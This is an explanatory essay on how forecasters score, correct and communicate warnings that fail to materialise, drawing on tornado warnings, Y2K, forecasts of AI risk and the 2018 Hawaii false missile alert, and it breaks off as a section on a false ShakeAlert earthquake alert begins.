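# How forecasters should correct and communicate warnings that fail to materialise

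## What a warning claims and how it can fail

Forecasters of rare and severe events, such as tornadoes, earthquakes, epidemics, recessions and harms from artificial intelligence (AI), often have to warn the public before they are sure. The event may then come late, do less damage than expected, or never come. Whether the warning was a mistake depends on what the forecaster claimed at the time, and that claim usually mixes a forecast with a decision.

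A forecast is the probability of an event, such as a 30% chance that a river floods a town by Friday night. A warning is a public statement that a harmful event is likely enough, or severe enough, to justify action now. Two officials can agree on the 30% and still disagree about whether to warn, because one is responsible for a campsite and the other for an empty car park. The forecast depends on evidence about the river, but the decision to warn also depends on how much people would lose in a flood and how much they would lose by leaving.

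Tornado forecasters in the United States keep the two apart by issuing separate products, which the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025) describes in sequence. The Storm Prediction Center, a national office of the National Weather Service, publishes outlooks for the next three days. If conditions start to favour several tornadoes, or a single intense one, it issues a watch, which typically lasts six to eight hours. A local office issues a warning only when someone has seen a tornado or radar indicates one. The warning names an area and a period and gives instructions, which for most people are to take shelter at once. The office either issues a warning or does not, and it gives no probability.

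### Counting hits and false alarms

Because each warning has a stated area and period, an office can check it afterwards. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, set out the four possible results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss (missed event) | All clear |

The Weather Service draws two measures from this table. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed:

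false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

The probability of detection is the share of events that a warning covered:

probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses)

Suppose an office issues 100 warnings, tornadoes follow 25 of them, and another 10 tornadoes strike without warning. Its false alarm ratio is 75/100, or 75%, and its probability of detection is 25/35, or about 71%. (The official calculation is finer. It splits each tornado's track into one-minute segments and gives partial credit when a warning covered only some of them.)

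Neither formula uses the all-clear cell, but a similar-sounding measure, the false alarm rate, does. It is the share of non-events for which someone issued a warning. If those 75 false alarms fell on 75 of 10,000 days without a tornado, the same office has a false alarm rate of 0.75% and a false alarm ratio of 75%. Even weather offices sometimes write "rate" when they mean the ratio, so readers should check the denominator of either figure.

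The ratio for US tornado warnings has been high for decades. Trainor and colleagues gave 74% over the five years before their study, and *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey study of the south-eastern states, put the average at 75%. Official figures for earlier years are similar. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) lists 76%, 74% and 77% for fiscal years 2003 to 2005, and sets a goal of 74%, or about three false alarms in every four warnings, for each year from 2007 to 2011.

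The current goal for false alarms is 71% or less. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the agency had met its goal in nine of the twelve years from fiscal 2011. So the 75% reported in the academic studies is probably a few points above the recent official figures.

These numbers all depend on where the forecaster drew the boundary. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touched down inside the warned area while the warning was in force, even if one touched down a field beyond the line or ten minutes after expiry. Until October 2007, offices warned whole counties. They then switched to smaller areas that follow the storm's likely track. Claims Journal (2017), an insurance trade publication, reported a national false-alarm rate of about 76% for the ten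 years before a tornado struck Greensburg, Kansas, in 2007 and about 73% for the ten years after. Officials told the publication that the switch made the two periods hard to compare, though some of the drop may reflect better forecasting.

Residents do not necessarily count false alarms the way forecasters do. Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was and got widely varying definitions. They also pointed out that no official channel tells the public afterwards that a particular warning was false, or why.

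### Why forecasters accept so many

Warning less often reduces false alarms but tends to increase missed events. A local National Weather Service office explains this trade-off with two extremes. Forecasters who warned for every small storm would catch nearly every tornado well in advance but raise a great many false alarms. Forecasters who waited for the strongest rotation, or for a sighting on the ground, would raise few false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time. Better radar or models can reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes. With the same tools, changing the warning threshold (the probability at which the forecaster decides to warn) mostly trades one kind of error for the other.

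When the National Weather Service missed its false alarm target in fiscal 2005, it explained that there was a strong statistical relationship between detecting more tornadoes and raising more false alarms. It added that the emergency managers and media it surveyed found the extra false alarms "tolerable" if they brought longer lead times and better detection. These professional users may be more patient with false alarms than a family woken by one at night.

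Roughly the opposite seems to have happened after a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, in spring 2011. Bewley and colleagues found that the false alarm ratio then improved slightly, while detection and lead time got worse. They could not establish the cause, but noted that the academic literature, particularly Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018), is consistent with forecasters having raised their threshold to avoid false alarms. Under that explanation, the agency issued fewer warnings and more tornadoes struck without warning. A lower false alarm ratio on its own is therefore weak evidence that a warning service has improved.

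### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists and economists have a simple model for choosing the threshold, called the cost-loss model. Suppose that protective action costs C whether or not the event happens, and prevents a loss of L if it does. Let p be the probability of the event.

A person who acts pays C for certain. A person who does not act loses, on average, p × L that acting would have prevented. Damage that would occur either way, such as the roof that comes off whether or not the family is in the cellar, falls on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Acting is the cheaper choice when

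C < p × L, which is the same as p > C/L.

If C = 5 and L = 100, in the same unit, the threshold is 5/100, or 5%. At a probability of 3%, the expected saving is 3, less than the 5 that protection costs, so it is better to do nothing. At 20%, the expected saving is 20, so it is much better to act.

Suppose a service is calibrated, so that events to which it gives 5% happen about one time in twenty, and it issues warnings at exactly 5%. In a typical run of twenty warnings, nineteen are false alarms. The false alarm ratio is 95%, even though the service has made no mistake. People who obey all twenty warnings spend 20 × 5 = 100, and people who ignore them all suffer one loss of 100. These totals are equal, as they should be at the threshold. If each warning instead carries a probability of 10%, eighteen of the twenty are typically false alarms, but obeying them all still costs 100, while ignoring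 them costs 200.

A real service warns whenever the probability is at or above its threshold, so its false alarm ratio reflects the average probability behind its warnings, not the threshold. If tornadoes follow a quarter of warnings, the average was about 25% and the threshold was lower. That 25% is the chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area. The risk to any one house is much smaller, because most houses in the area will escape even when a tornado occurs there. A household applying the rule needs to use this smaller risk as its p and weigh it against the very large loss of being caught in the open.

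The rule is also limited because C and L differ from person to person (C is higher for moving a hospital ward than for walking downstairs). No single public threshold therefore suits everyone, which is one argument for publishing the probability along with the warning. The rule also counts C as the only harm from a false alarm. The tornado studies disagree on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed the next warning. If they do, the harm is greater than C, and the threshold has to take account of it.

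L has no upper limit, so anyone who claims a large enough loss can justify a warning at almost any probability, and no year without the event will count against them. The rule constrains forecasters only if they commit to at least rough values of p, C and L before the outcome is known.

### Four outcomes that look like failure

Suppose a river authority warns on Wednesday that the river will flood the houses on the east bank by Friday night, but on Saturday morning the houses are dry. At least four things could explain this, although residents will say the authority was wrong.

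The flood may be late, with the crest still moving downstream and due to arrive on Sunday. The authority correctly predicted the danger but got the date wrong, and anyone who went home on Saturday is worse off than if they had heard no warning. Strict scoring counts the expired warning as a false alarm and, unless a new warning covers the flood, also counts the flood as a missed event. Until Sunday, nobody on the east bank can tell whether the flood is late or not coming.

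The event may be weaker than forecast. For example, the river may leave its banks on Friday and cover the fields but not the houses. Whether this is a hit depends on how the authority defined the event. Tornado scoring is lenient because any tornado inside the warned area verifies the warning. Bewley and colleagues report about 1,400 tornadoes a year between fiscal 2008 and 2022, of which on average only 44 rated EF3 or higher on the scale from EF0 to EF5. Many warnings that count as hits must therefore precede tornadoes that do light or moderate damage, and a resident who expected devastation could reasonably think the warning exaggerated.

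The rain may stop and the river may peak below its bank, so no flood follows. This is a false alarm in the strict sense. It does not show that the forecast was bad, because a 30% chance of a flood is also a 70% chance of no flood.

A predicted event may also fail to happen because people averted it. The authority opened a relief channel on Thursday because of its own forecast, and the water went elsewhere. This is the prevention paradox, in which a warning looks false because it worked. It can occur with floods, epidemics and the release of dangerous products, but not with tornadoes, because a tornado warning can reduce deaths without changing whether the official count records a tornado. A forecaster who was simply wrong could also claim that the warning prevented the harm, so the claim needs evidence that people acted and that their action was large enough to explain why the harm did not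 occur.

### Revision and correction

The river authority may also change its forecast before Friday. A revision is a change made because new evidence has come in. If Thursday's gauges show less water upstream and the authority lowers its probability from 30% to 10%, it has revised the forecast, and 30% was still a reasonable figure on Wednesday. A correction fixes a mistake in the earlier version. If an engineer finds on Thursday that someone entered the gauge reading in feet instead of metres, the 30% was already wrong when the authority published it.

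One way to tell a revision from a correction is to ask what a careful forecaster would have published with only the information available on Wednesday. If they would also have published 30%, the change is a revision. Otherwise, at least part of it is a correction. Many changes are both, as when a team updates its model with new data and repairs an old error in the same week. The team should then say how much of the change came from each. Presenting a correction as a revision hides an error that others may have relied on, while apologising for an ordinary revision teaches the audience that changing a forecast is an admission of fault.

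### Warnings about AI

Public warnings about AI are of several kinds, and what would count as a false alarm differs from one to another.

Some warnings include a dated forecast of advanced AI, such as systems that can do most intellectual work as well as people can or carry out AI research unaided. Independent researchers, small forecasting groups, surveys of AI specialists, prediction platforms such as Metaculus and the heads of AI companies all issue such forecasts. A forecast becomes a warning when its author adds that governments or firms should prepare now. The headline date is often a median, meaning that the author gives the event a 50% chance of happening by then. A calibrated forecaster should expect events to happen after their median dates half the time, so lateness alone is poor evidence of error.

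AI developers issue a different kind of warning when they announce that a new model may have reached a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published policies that describe such capabilities and the safeguards they call for. As a precaution, a developer may issue a warning before its tests are conclusive. Because the warning is about the capability, it is a false alarm if later tests show that the model never had it, but not merely because no attack follows. The safeguards may also have prevented an attack, but the company has an interest in claiming credit for this and usually holds most of the evidence.

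The remaining kind is the prediction of a specific harm, such as fabricated videos swinging a particular election or AI eliminating a given share of jobs in an occupation by a given year. Academics, government agencies, campaign groups and company executives make these predictions. They most resemble a tornado warning when they specify a place, a period and a level of damage. A forecaster who gives no period can always say the harm is still to come, and can count almost any incident as a hit if the prediction doesn't specify a level of damage.

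Tornado offices also issue enough warnings to measure their false alarm ratio and see how it changes when they adjust their warning threshold. Someone who forecasts the arrival of human-level AI, however well they word the warning, may have only one outcome to check it against, years later. Until then, others have to judge the warning by its reasoning, its stated probability and any intermediate events it predicted.

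## Deciding whether a warning was wrong

Before judging a warning whose deadline has passed, a reviewer has to establish, in this order, what the forecaster claimed, when the claim expired, what would count as the event, and what happened. The order matters because people's memory of a forecast changes once they know the result. In *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Collins records that many experts claimed to have given the eventual outcome a higher probability than they really had. A reviewer should therefore work from the original text of the warning rather than anyone's memory of it.

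### From the claim to the verdict

When a river authority warns on Wednesday of a flood by Friday night, the warning is easy to judge if it includes a probability, such as 30%. If the authority says only that a flood "might happen", residents can't tell what probability it means. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the phrase can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. The authority could then call the warning a success whether or not the river floods.

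The deadline is Friday night. If a warning has no deadline, a reviewer cannot fairly invent one afterwards, but can ask the forecaster to set one now and judge the warning against it from then on.

Resolution criteria are rules written beforehand for deciding whether the event has happened. "Flood" could mean water in the fields or in a kitchen, so the authority might specify water above the doorstep of at least one house on the east bank.

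Precise criteria can still fail to measure what people care about. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives an example from the forecasting website Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defines parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak to mean much for policy. A warning can therefore meet its criteria without the feared harm occurring, or fail to meet them even though the harm occurs in another form. The reviewer should score the warning by its original criteria and note the discrepancy separately.

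Somebody other than the forecaster should then record the outcome, preferably before anyone argues about what it means.

The decision to warn and the forecast should be judged separately. If the authority forecast a 30% chance of the event and its warning threshold was 5%, it was right to warn, given its forecast. One dry weekend is not enough to show whether 30% was a good forecast.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

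To check a forecaster's calibration, a reviewer collects all the forecasts of about 10%, sees whether about one in ten of the events happened, and does the same for 20%, 30% and so on.

Checking whether a service's probabilities are accurate takes many forecasts when the events are rare. If a service correctly gives a 5% chance to each of twenty independent events, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens. Out of a hundred such events, five would happen on average, but any number from one to nine would be unremarkable.

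Calibration also doesn't measure whether a forecaster can tell a dangerous day from a safe one. Suppose a river floods on 10 days out of 100. Forecaster A says 10% every day. Forecaster B says 40% on 20 days, 8 of which have floods, and 2.5% on the other 80, 2 of which have floods. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help people decide when to move their furniture upstairs.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both qualities. In its usual form for yes-or-no events, it is

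Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the river example, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.0675.

A single forecast's Brier score mostly reflects luck. A 30% flood forecast scores 0.09 if the houses stay dry and 0.49 if they flood, whether or not 30% was the right probability.

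The Brier score also separates forecasters poorly when events are rare. Suppose the event happens once in every twenty forecasts. A forecaster who said 5% each time scores 0.0475. A rival who said 0.5% each time, and so understated the risk tenfold, scores 0.0495, which is only 0.002 worse.

### Ten failed warnings

A more direct way to compare two forecasters is to calculate how probable the actual results were under each one's forecasts. Suppose one forecaster warns of ten independent events, giving each a 5% chance, while a rival gives each a 0.5% chance, and none of the events happens.

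If the forecaster's figure was right, the chance of ten failures was 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the rival's figure was right, it was 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, which is about 1.6 times as high. A reviewer who initially thought the two equally credible should now give the rival about a 61% chance of having had the better figure.

The same ten failures are far more damaging to someone who stated a higher probability:

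| Probability stated in each warning | Chance that all ten fail, if that figure is right | Odds favouring a rival who said 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 35% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 20% | 11% | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 970 to 1 |

After one failed warning at 5%, the odds favour a rival who said 0.5% by only 1.05 to 1, which is almost no evidence. It would take about 65 failures in a row to reach 20 to 1. A single hit favours the forecaster who said 5% by 10 to 1, because that forecast was ten times as high, so one hit cancels about fifty failures.

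These figures depend on the warnings being independent. If all ten rest on the same assumption, such as a single economic model that predicts a recession every year, they may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case they count as one warning, and even the forecaster who said 50% ten times trails the rival by only 2 to 1.

A forecaster who gave no probability cannot be judged fairly by this method. Ten failed warnings might be almost no evidence against the forecaster or close to conclusive, depending on the probability the forecaster had in mind. Critics will tend to assume that the warning meant "probably", while supporters will assume that it meant "possibly".

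The cost-loss rule can sometimes give a minimum for the missing probability, but not a best estimate. For example, advice to spend 5 to avoid a loss of 100 implies a probability of at least 5%.

### Close calls

Strict scoring counts a warning as a false alarm whether a tornado touches down just outside the warned area or none forms at all. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False Alarms and Close Calls*, argued that scoring warnings only as hits or misses misrepresents forecasters' ability because it gives them no credit for coming close. They proposed a model of warning accuracy with a separate category for close calls.

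An office with 25 hits and 75 false alarms might find that in 15 of the false alarms, a tornado struck just outside the warned area or just after the warning expired. Reporting 25 hits, 15 close calls and 60 complete false alarms would be more informative than reporting only a false alarm ratio of 75%. The close calls suggest that the forecasters recognised dangerous storms but set the boundary or expiry time badly, a problem the office would fix differently from a tendency to see danger in harmless storms.

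If an office gives some credit for near misses, almost anything can look close afterwards. The office can limit this risk by fixing the margin in advance, for example at five kilometres or fifteen minutes. It should also keep publishing the strict figure, which gives no credit for near misses, so that nobody can improve the record by widening the margin. The same margin should apply inside the warned area, so that a brief, weak tornado that only just crossed the boundary counts as a marginal hit.

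### How experts defend failed predictions

According to *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (Tetlock, 1998), experts do not apply that symmetry unprompted. Tetlock measured how strongly individual professional observers of world politics preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions, then looked at how they reacted to claims that history had nearly gone another way.

In one study, experts tended to reject claims that threatened their preferred account of the past. For example, someone who thinks a war was inevitable has reason to dislike the suggestion that one assassin's missed shot would have prevented it.

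In the other study, the experts had made conditional forecasts ("if this happens, that will follow"), some of which had failed. This time they tended to accept that history had nearly gone another way, because that protected their forecasts. An expert who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point to the coup of August 1991 and say that the hardliners almost won. Tetlock summed up the pattern in the paper's subtitle, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". This pattern was stronger in both studies among experts who preferred simplicity and firm conclusions.

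*Forecasting tournaments* describes a related defence, in which the forecaster admits only that the timing was wrong and says the event will happen eventually.

In later work, Tetlock measured how much experts changed their beliefs after a surprising result. He divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. He used the probabilities they had stated beforehand to calculate how far the result should have shifted their beliefs. Collins reports that foxes shifted by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by about 19%. If an expert's confidence in a theory should have fallen by 30 percentage points, a typical fox would have lowered it by about 18 and a typical hedgehog by about 6. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after a result that should have made them less confident.

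These studies concern experts on politics, who rarely get quick or clear feedback. The same experts might behave differently if they were scored every day, as weather forecasters are. The results also don't show that every such defence is false, since some predictions do fail narrowly and some events happen later than predicted.

"Almost right" is a legitimate defence when evidence of the near miss is independent of the theory being tested. A river gauge that peaked two centimetres below the bank is good evidence of a near flood. A forecaster's feeling that a crisis could easily have tipped over is much weaker evidence. The defence is also stronger if the forecaster accepts close calls that count against them, including their own lucky successes.

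A forecaster can legitimately say that only the timing was off if the original warning described the date as uncertain, or if the process behind the event is visibly still under way, like a flood crest moving downstream. The forecaster should then state a new deadline and a new probability, and keep the expired warning on the record as a failure. Otherwise the warning no longer has a deadline and can never be shown to be wrong.

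### Harm that a warning may have averted

Forecasters can also say that people prevented the harm by acting on the warning. The best-known dispute about this prevention paradox concerns the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K.

Many computer systems stored years as two digits, so 2000 looked the same as 1900. Programs that sorted dates or calculated the time between them could give wrong answers or stop. During the 1990s, many people feared power cuts, failed water supplies and lost bank records. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost of preparing at $300 billion to $500 billion, though he warns that there is little good evidence for the figure. Most people noticed no problems when the date changed.

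Thomas considers the repair work a major success. Quiggin (2005) concludes in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected. Neither is neutral. Thomas led international Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, and Quiggin, an economist, had spent 1999 writing articles that made fun of the scare.

The best evidence for averted harm comes from tests in which engineers moved the clocks forward on unrepaired systems. Thomas describes a 1998 test by a Swedish nuclear utility in which the reactor's computers shut it down. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. These tests are persuasive because each system had worked normally until the date changed.

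Some faults also remained after the repairs and did harm. A computer system in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the syndrome.

But the evidence that faulty machines would have caused a national emergency is weaker. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 of them, about 10%, used dates. About three of those 83 (4%) had a problem with the year 2000. Kraft still had reason to look for them, since it would have to stop any process it could not monitor. Thomas also accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat somewhat, and that systems depended on each other less than people had feared.

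One natural way to test whether preparation prevented harm is to compare places that prepared with places that did not. Quiggin (2005) makes this comparison in *Mini Y2K on the way* and takes the lack of trouble in countries that did almost nothing as clear evidence that people had overstated the risk. Nextgov (1999), a news outlet that covers government technology, reported few problems in many countries that had spent much less time and money than the United States. Members of Congress had named China, Russia and Italy as likely trouble spots. Thomas quotes an estimate of 1999 spending per telephone line, using the number of lines as a rough guide to how much technology each country had to fix. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy about $97 and Venezuela about $38.

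If repairs were what prevented disaster, countries that did fewer of them should have suffered more, and they apparently did not. This is a serious problem for the view that the whole sum was necessary. But the comparison is less clean than it looks. Umpleby (2017), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, gives several reasons, drawn largely from a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000:

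- Italy's government started very late, but multinational companies had already been working with the country's utilities and key businesses, apparently without telling the government.
- Russian and Ukrainian engineers ran some power stations by hand, and repaired essential equipment with American and European help.
- Many poorer countries had few computers to fix.
- Those who started late could learn from others which equipment was vulnerable, and check only that.

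Late starters also had better tools. According to Thomas, repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and eventually only a few pennies. A country that spent little could therefore have repaired a lot, and some of the benefit of American spending went to people who hadn't paid for it.

A more informative comparison would be between organisations in the same country with similar equipment, some of which made repairs in advance while others waited. In *Y2K*, a post written about 25 years after the event, Quiggin describes a 30-page American report that claimed success for the programme as a whole but concluded that small businesses had been right to "fix on failure", meaning to wait until something broke. He also points out that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or what the alternatives would have cost. So a definite verdict on the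 whole programme is probably impossible. Given the clock tests, repairs to critical systems probably prevented some serious failures, but the experience of small businesses and late starters suggests that a cheaper, more selective effort would have prevented most of them.

Forecasters can make it easier to settle disputes over whether a warning was wrong by giving two probabilities at the start, one if nobody acts and one if people take the recommended steps. They can also say what evidence they expect to see if the warning works, such as faults found in tests or failures among those who ignored the advice. If people took no relevant action, the forecast for inaction applies, and the forecaster can't claim that the warning prevented the harm.

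### Extinction forecasts and track records

No one can score a forecast of human extinction by counting hits and misses, because nobody would be left to record a hit. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, because nobody can show that those estimates are reliable.

They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster could defend by pointing to an accurate record on other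 questions.

People's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasters with strong records on other subjects, the median was 0.38%.

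Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions does not help a reviewer judge forecasts of rare risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very rare risks. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A reviewer using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of F's average score being better than G's. The reviewer would need about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened.

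The numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation on the same assumptions gives about 100,000 forecasts under either score, about 1,000 of them for events with a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration is even easier to detect in a forecaster who issues many warnings of the same kind. If a forecaster gave each of about 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happened, the evidence would favour, by about 20 to 1, a rival who had given each a one-in-a-million chance.

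So reviewers can detect exaggerated tail risks in principle, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't concede this. Their conclusion about extinction still holds, because reviewers don't have 300 separate extinction forecasts to check, and a forecaster who is accurate about other rare events might not be accurate about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to a brilliant election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

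The scoring rules may also push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives an infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens, while exaggerating a tiny risk adds almost no penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of their range.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to policymakers treating extinction probabilities as if they came from a validated method. When they reissued the essay in 2026, they added that they were not accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that they still favoured numerical forecasts in general. Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel that makes forecasts about AI.

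In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replied to the original essay, arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. This is a good reason to prefer "5% by 2030" to "a real danger", but it does not answer the objection about extinction itself, where forecasters have no track record to check.

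Katja Grace, a researcher who co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, has the opposite worry, that people who see real dangers will keep quiet. She writes on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that people have asked her whether AI safety advocates "cried wolf" about some earlier GPT model. She knew of nobody who had, but regretted rushing to say so, because her denial implied that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. She argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth raising up to ninety-nine false alarms to stop one attack. Her argument applies the cost-loss rule with a threshold of 1%, and like that rule it assumes that people still respond to the hundredth alarm.

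Grace recognises that people could use this reasoning to excuse any number of alarms. She therefore proposes collecting detailed records of the predictions a person or movement has made, and scoring them properly.

Such a record would need to include forgotten warnings, since critics will remember the embarrassing failures and supporters the successes. For a movement, someone would also have to decide beforehand whose predictions count. Even then, the ten-warnings example suggests that it would take dozens of independent low-probability warnings to learn much about any one forecaster, unless some of the events happened.

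Grace's proposal and the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor conflict less than they first appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, such as results on particular tests or effects on the economy, and accept that skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. Scoring such forecasts could test many steps in an argument for extinction risk. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasts AI progress over several years, contains dated predictions that readers can grade. Repeated failures would make the conclusion that depends on those predictions less credible. If the predictions succeed, they support the forecaster's account of how fast AI is improving, but they don't test the final step, from very capable AI to extinction.

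The remaining disagreement is about what to do while that step is untested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might be underestimating the risk, but they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development, because restrictions take away people's freedom. Someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than a delay in technology would put the burden on the developers. The cost-loss rule can't settle this for an expensive measure with a threshold of 1%, because some estimates from the 2022 tournament are above 1% and others are below it. For a cheap measure with a threshold of 0.01%, most of those estimates are above the threshold, so the rule favours acting. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

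## How warning services withdraw alerts and review them afterwards

Agencies that routinely warn the public need ways to cancel a mistaken alert, end one that is no longer needed, and check later whether each was justified. They adopted many of their procedures after public failures, and the inquiries that followed record in detail how withdrawals go wrong.

### Cancelling a false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned people across the state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way and told them to take shelter. There was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems.

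*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) is an early account written for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US alert systems. A supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recording to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also included the line "this is not a drill", which was not in the drill's script. One officer later wrote that they had heard only that line and believed the threat was real. The officer picked the live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together, then clicked "yes" at a confirmation prompt that was the same for both.

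Wiley's timeline shows what the agency did next:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert has gone out |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel further transmission of the alert |
| 8:13–8:26 | Staff contact county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public jam the phone lines |
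| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor, who had not known his Twitter password, reposts the notice |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction over the alert systems |
| 8:31 | A manager starts to prepare the correction, after a call to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out |

The agency discovered its mistake within about two minutes, but staff didn't meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems until 18 minutes later. They spent four minutes choosing a category for the message and checking the choice with FEMA, then 14 more preparing and sending it.

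The cancellation at 8:12 told broadcasting and phone equipment to stop repeating the alert, but it did not remove the message from anyone's screen or send an all-clear. FEMA's *Updating and Canceling Alerts* (2020) now warns local agencies that the public will not see a cancellation, so they have to send a new alert to correct an old one.

The agency had no such message ready. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that the checklist for the drill had no procedure for an all-clear. Hara (2018), in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, the state's own review, found that the checklist also left out the agency's public information officer. The agency had begun its missile drills before it finished the underlying plan, which did not explain how to decide on an all-clear or a false-alert message. Hara also found a widespread belief that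 the governor and other elected officials were mainly responsible for warning the public, although state law gives that job to the agency's warning centre.

One employee made the delay worse. According to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, a state investigation found that the employee who had sent the alert did not respond when told to cancel it, and a colleague had to take over the computer. Busy phone lines are a weaker explanation for the delay. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), a trade summary, quotes the FCC's finding that calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's few staff. But the FCC found no evidence that congestion had stopped staff from reaching other authorities or FEMA, and none of them had used the priority phone service available to them.

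After the alert, the agency wrote a template for correcting false alerts and required two qualified officers to approve every alert and test. It told supervisors to expect advance notice of drills and asked its software supplier to separate tests from live alerts. It also suspended the missile drills and appointed a new administrator. The FCC's final report made eleven recommendations to agencies across the country, including written procedures for responding to a false alert. McGinnis had told the senators that such procedures should require agencies to send a correction over every system that carried the original alert.

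A template would have saved much of the time after 8:27, but not the 18 minutes before that, when the agency knew the alert was false and was telling broadcasters and county officials one at a time. Agencies can shorten that period only if someone on each shift knows they may send the correction without asking. FEMA's guidance makes clear that a local agency does not legally need permission from FEMA or the FCC to update or cancel an alert.

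Even a prompt correction over the right system will miss some people. FEMA notes that a phone may receive an alert but not the follow-up if its owner has since left the area or switched alerts off. Broadcasters do not have to carry local and state alerts, and FEMA says they will probably not pass on updates or cancellations. According to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), a phone moving between networks can also display the same alert twice, as may have happened during the Los Angeles County wildfires of 2025. A repeat that arrived after a correction could alarm people again. The FCC has proposed giving each alert a single identifier so that phones can recognise duplicates.

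The same proposal would make broadcasters reject internet-based alerts that carry no digital signature. At present they must reject alerts with an invalid signature but may broadcast those with none. The change would help against forged alerts, but a signature proves only who sent a message. The Hawaii alert came from an authorised officer through the official gateway, so it would have passed the check.

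### A false earthquake alert from an automated system

A check by a second person could have stopped Hawaii's alert, but the US Geological Survey (USGS) does not have that option with ShakeAlert, an automated system that detects west coast earthquakes and gives people a few seconds' notice of shaking. On 4 December 2025, phones in Nevada and northern California displayed an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Some were in the San Francisco Bay Area, more than 200 miles away.

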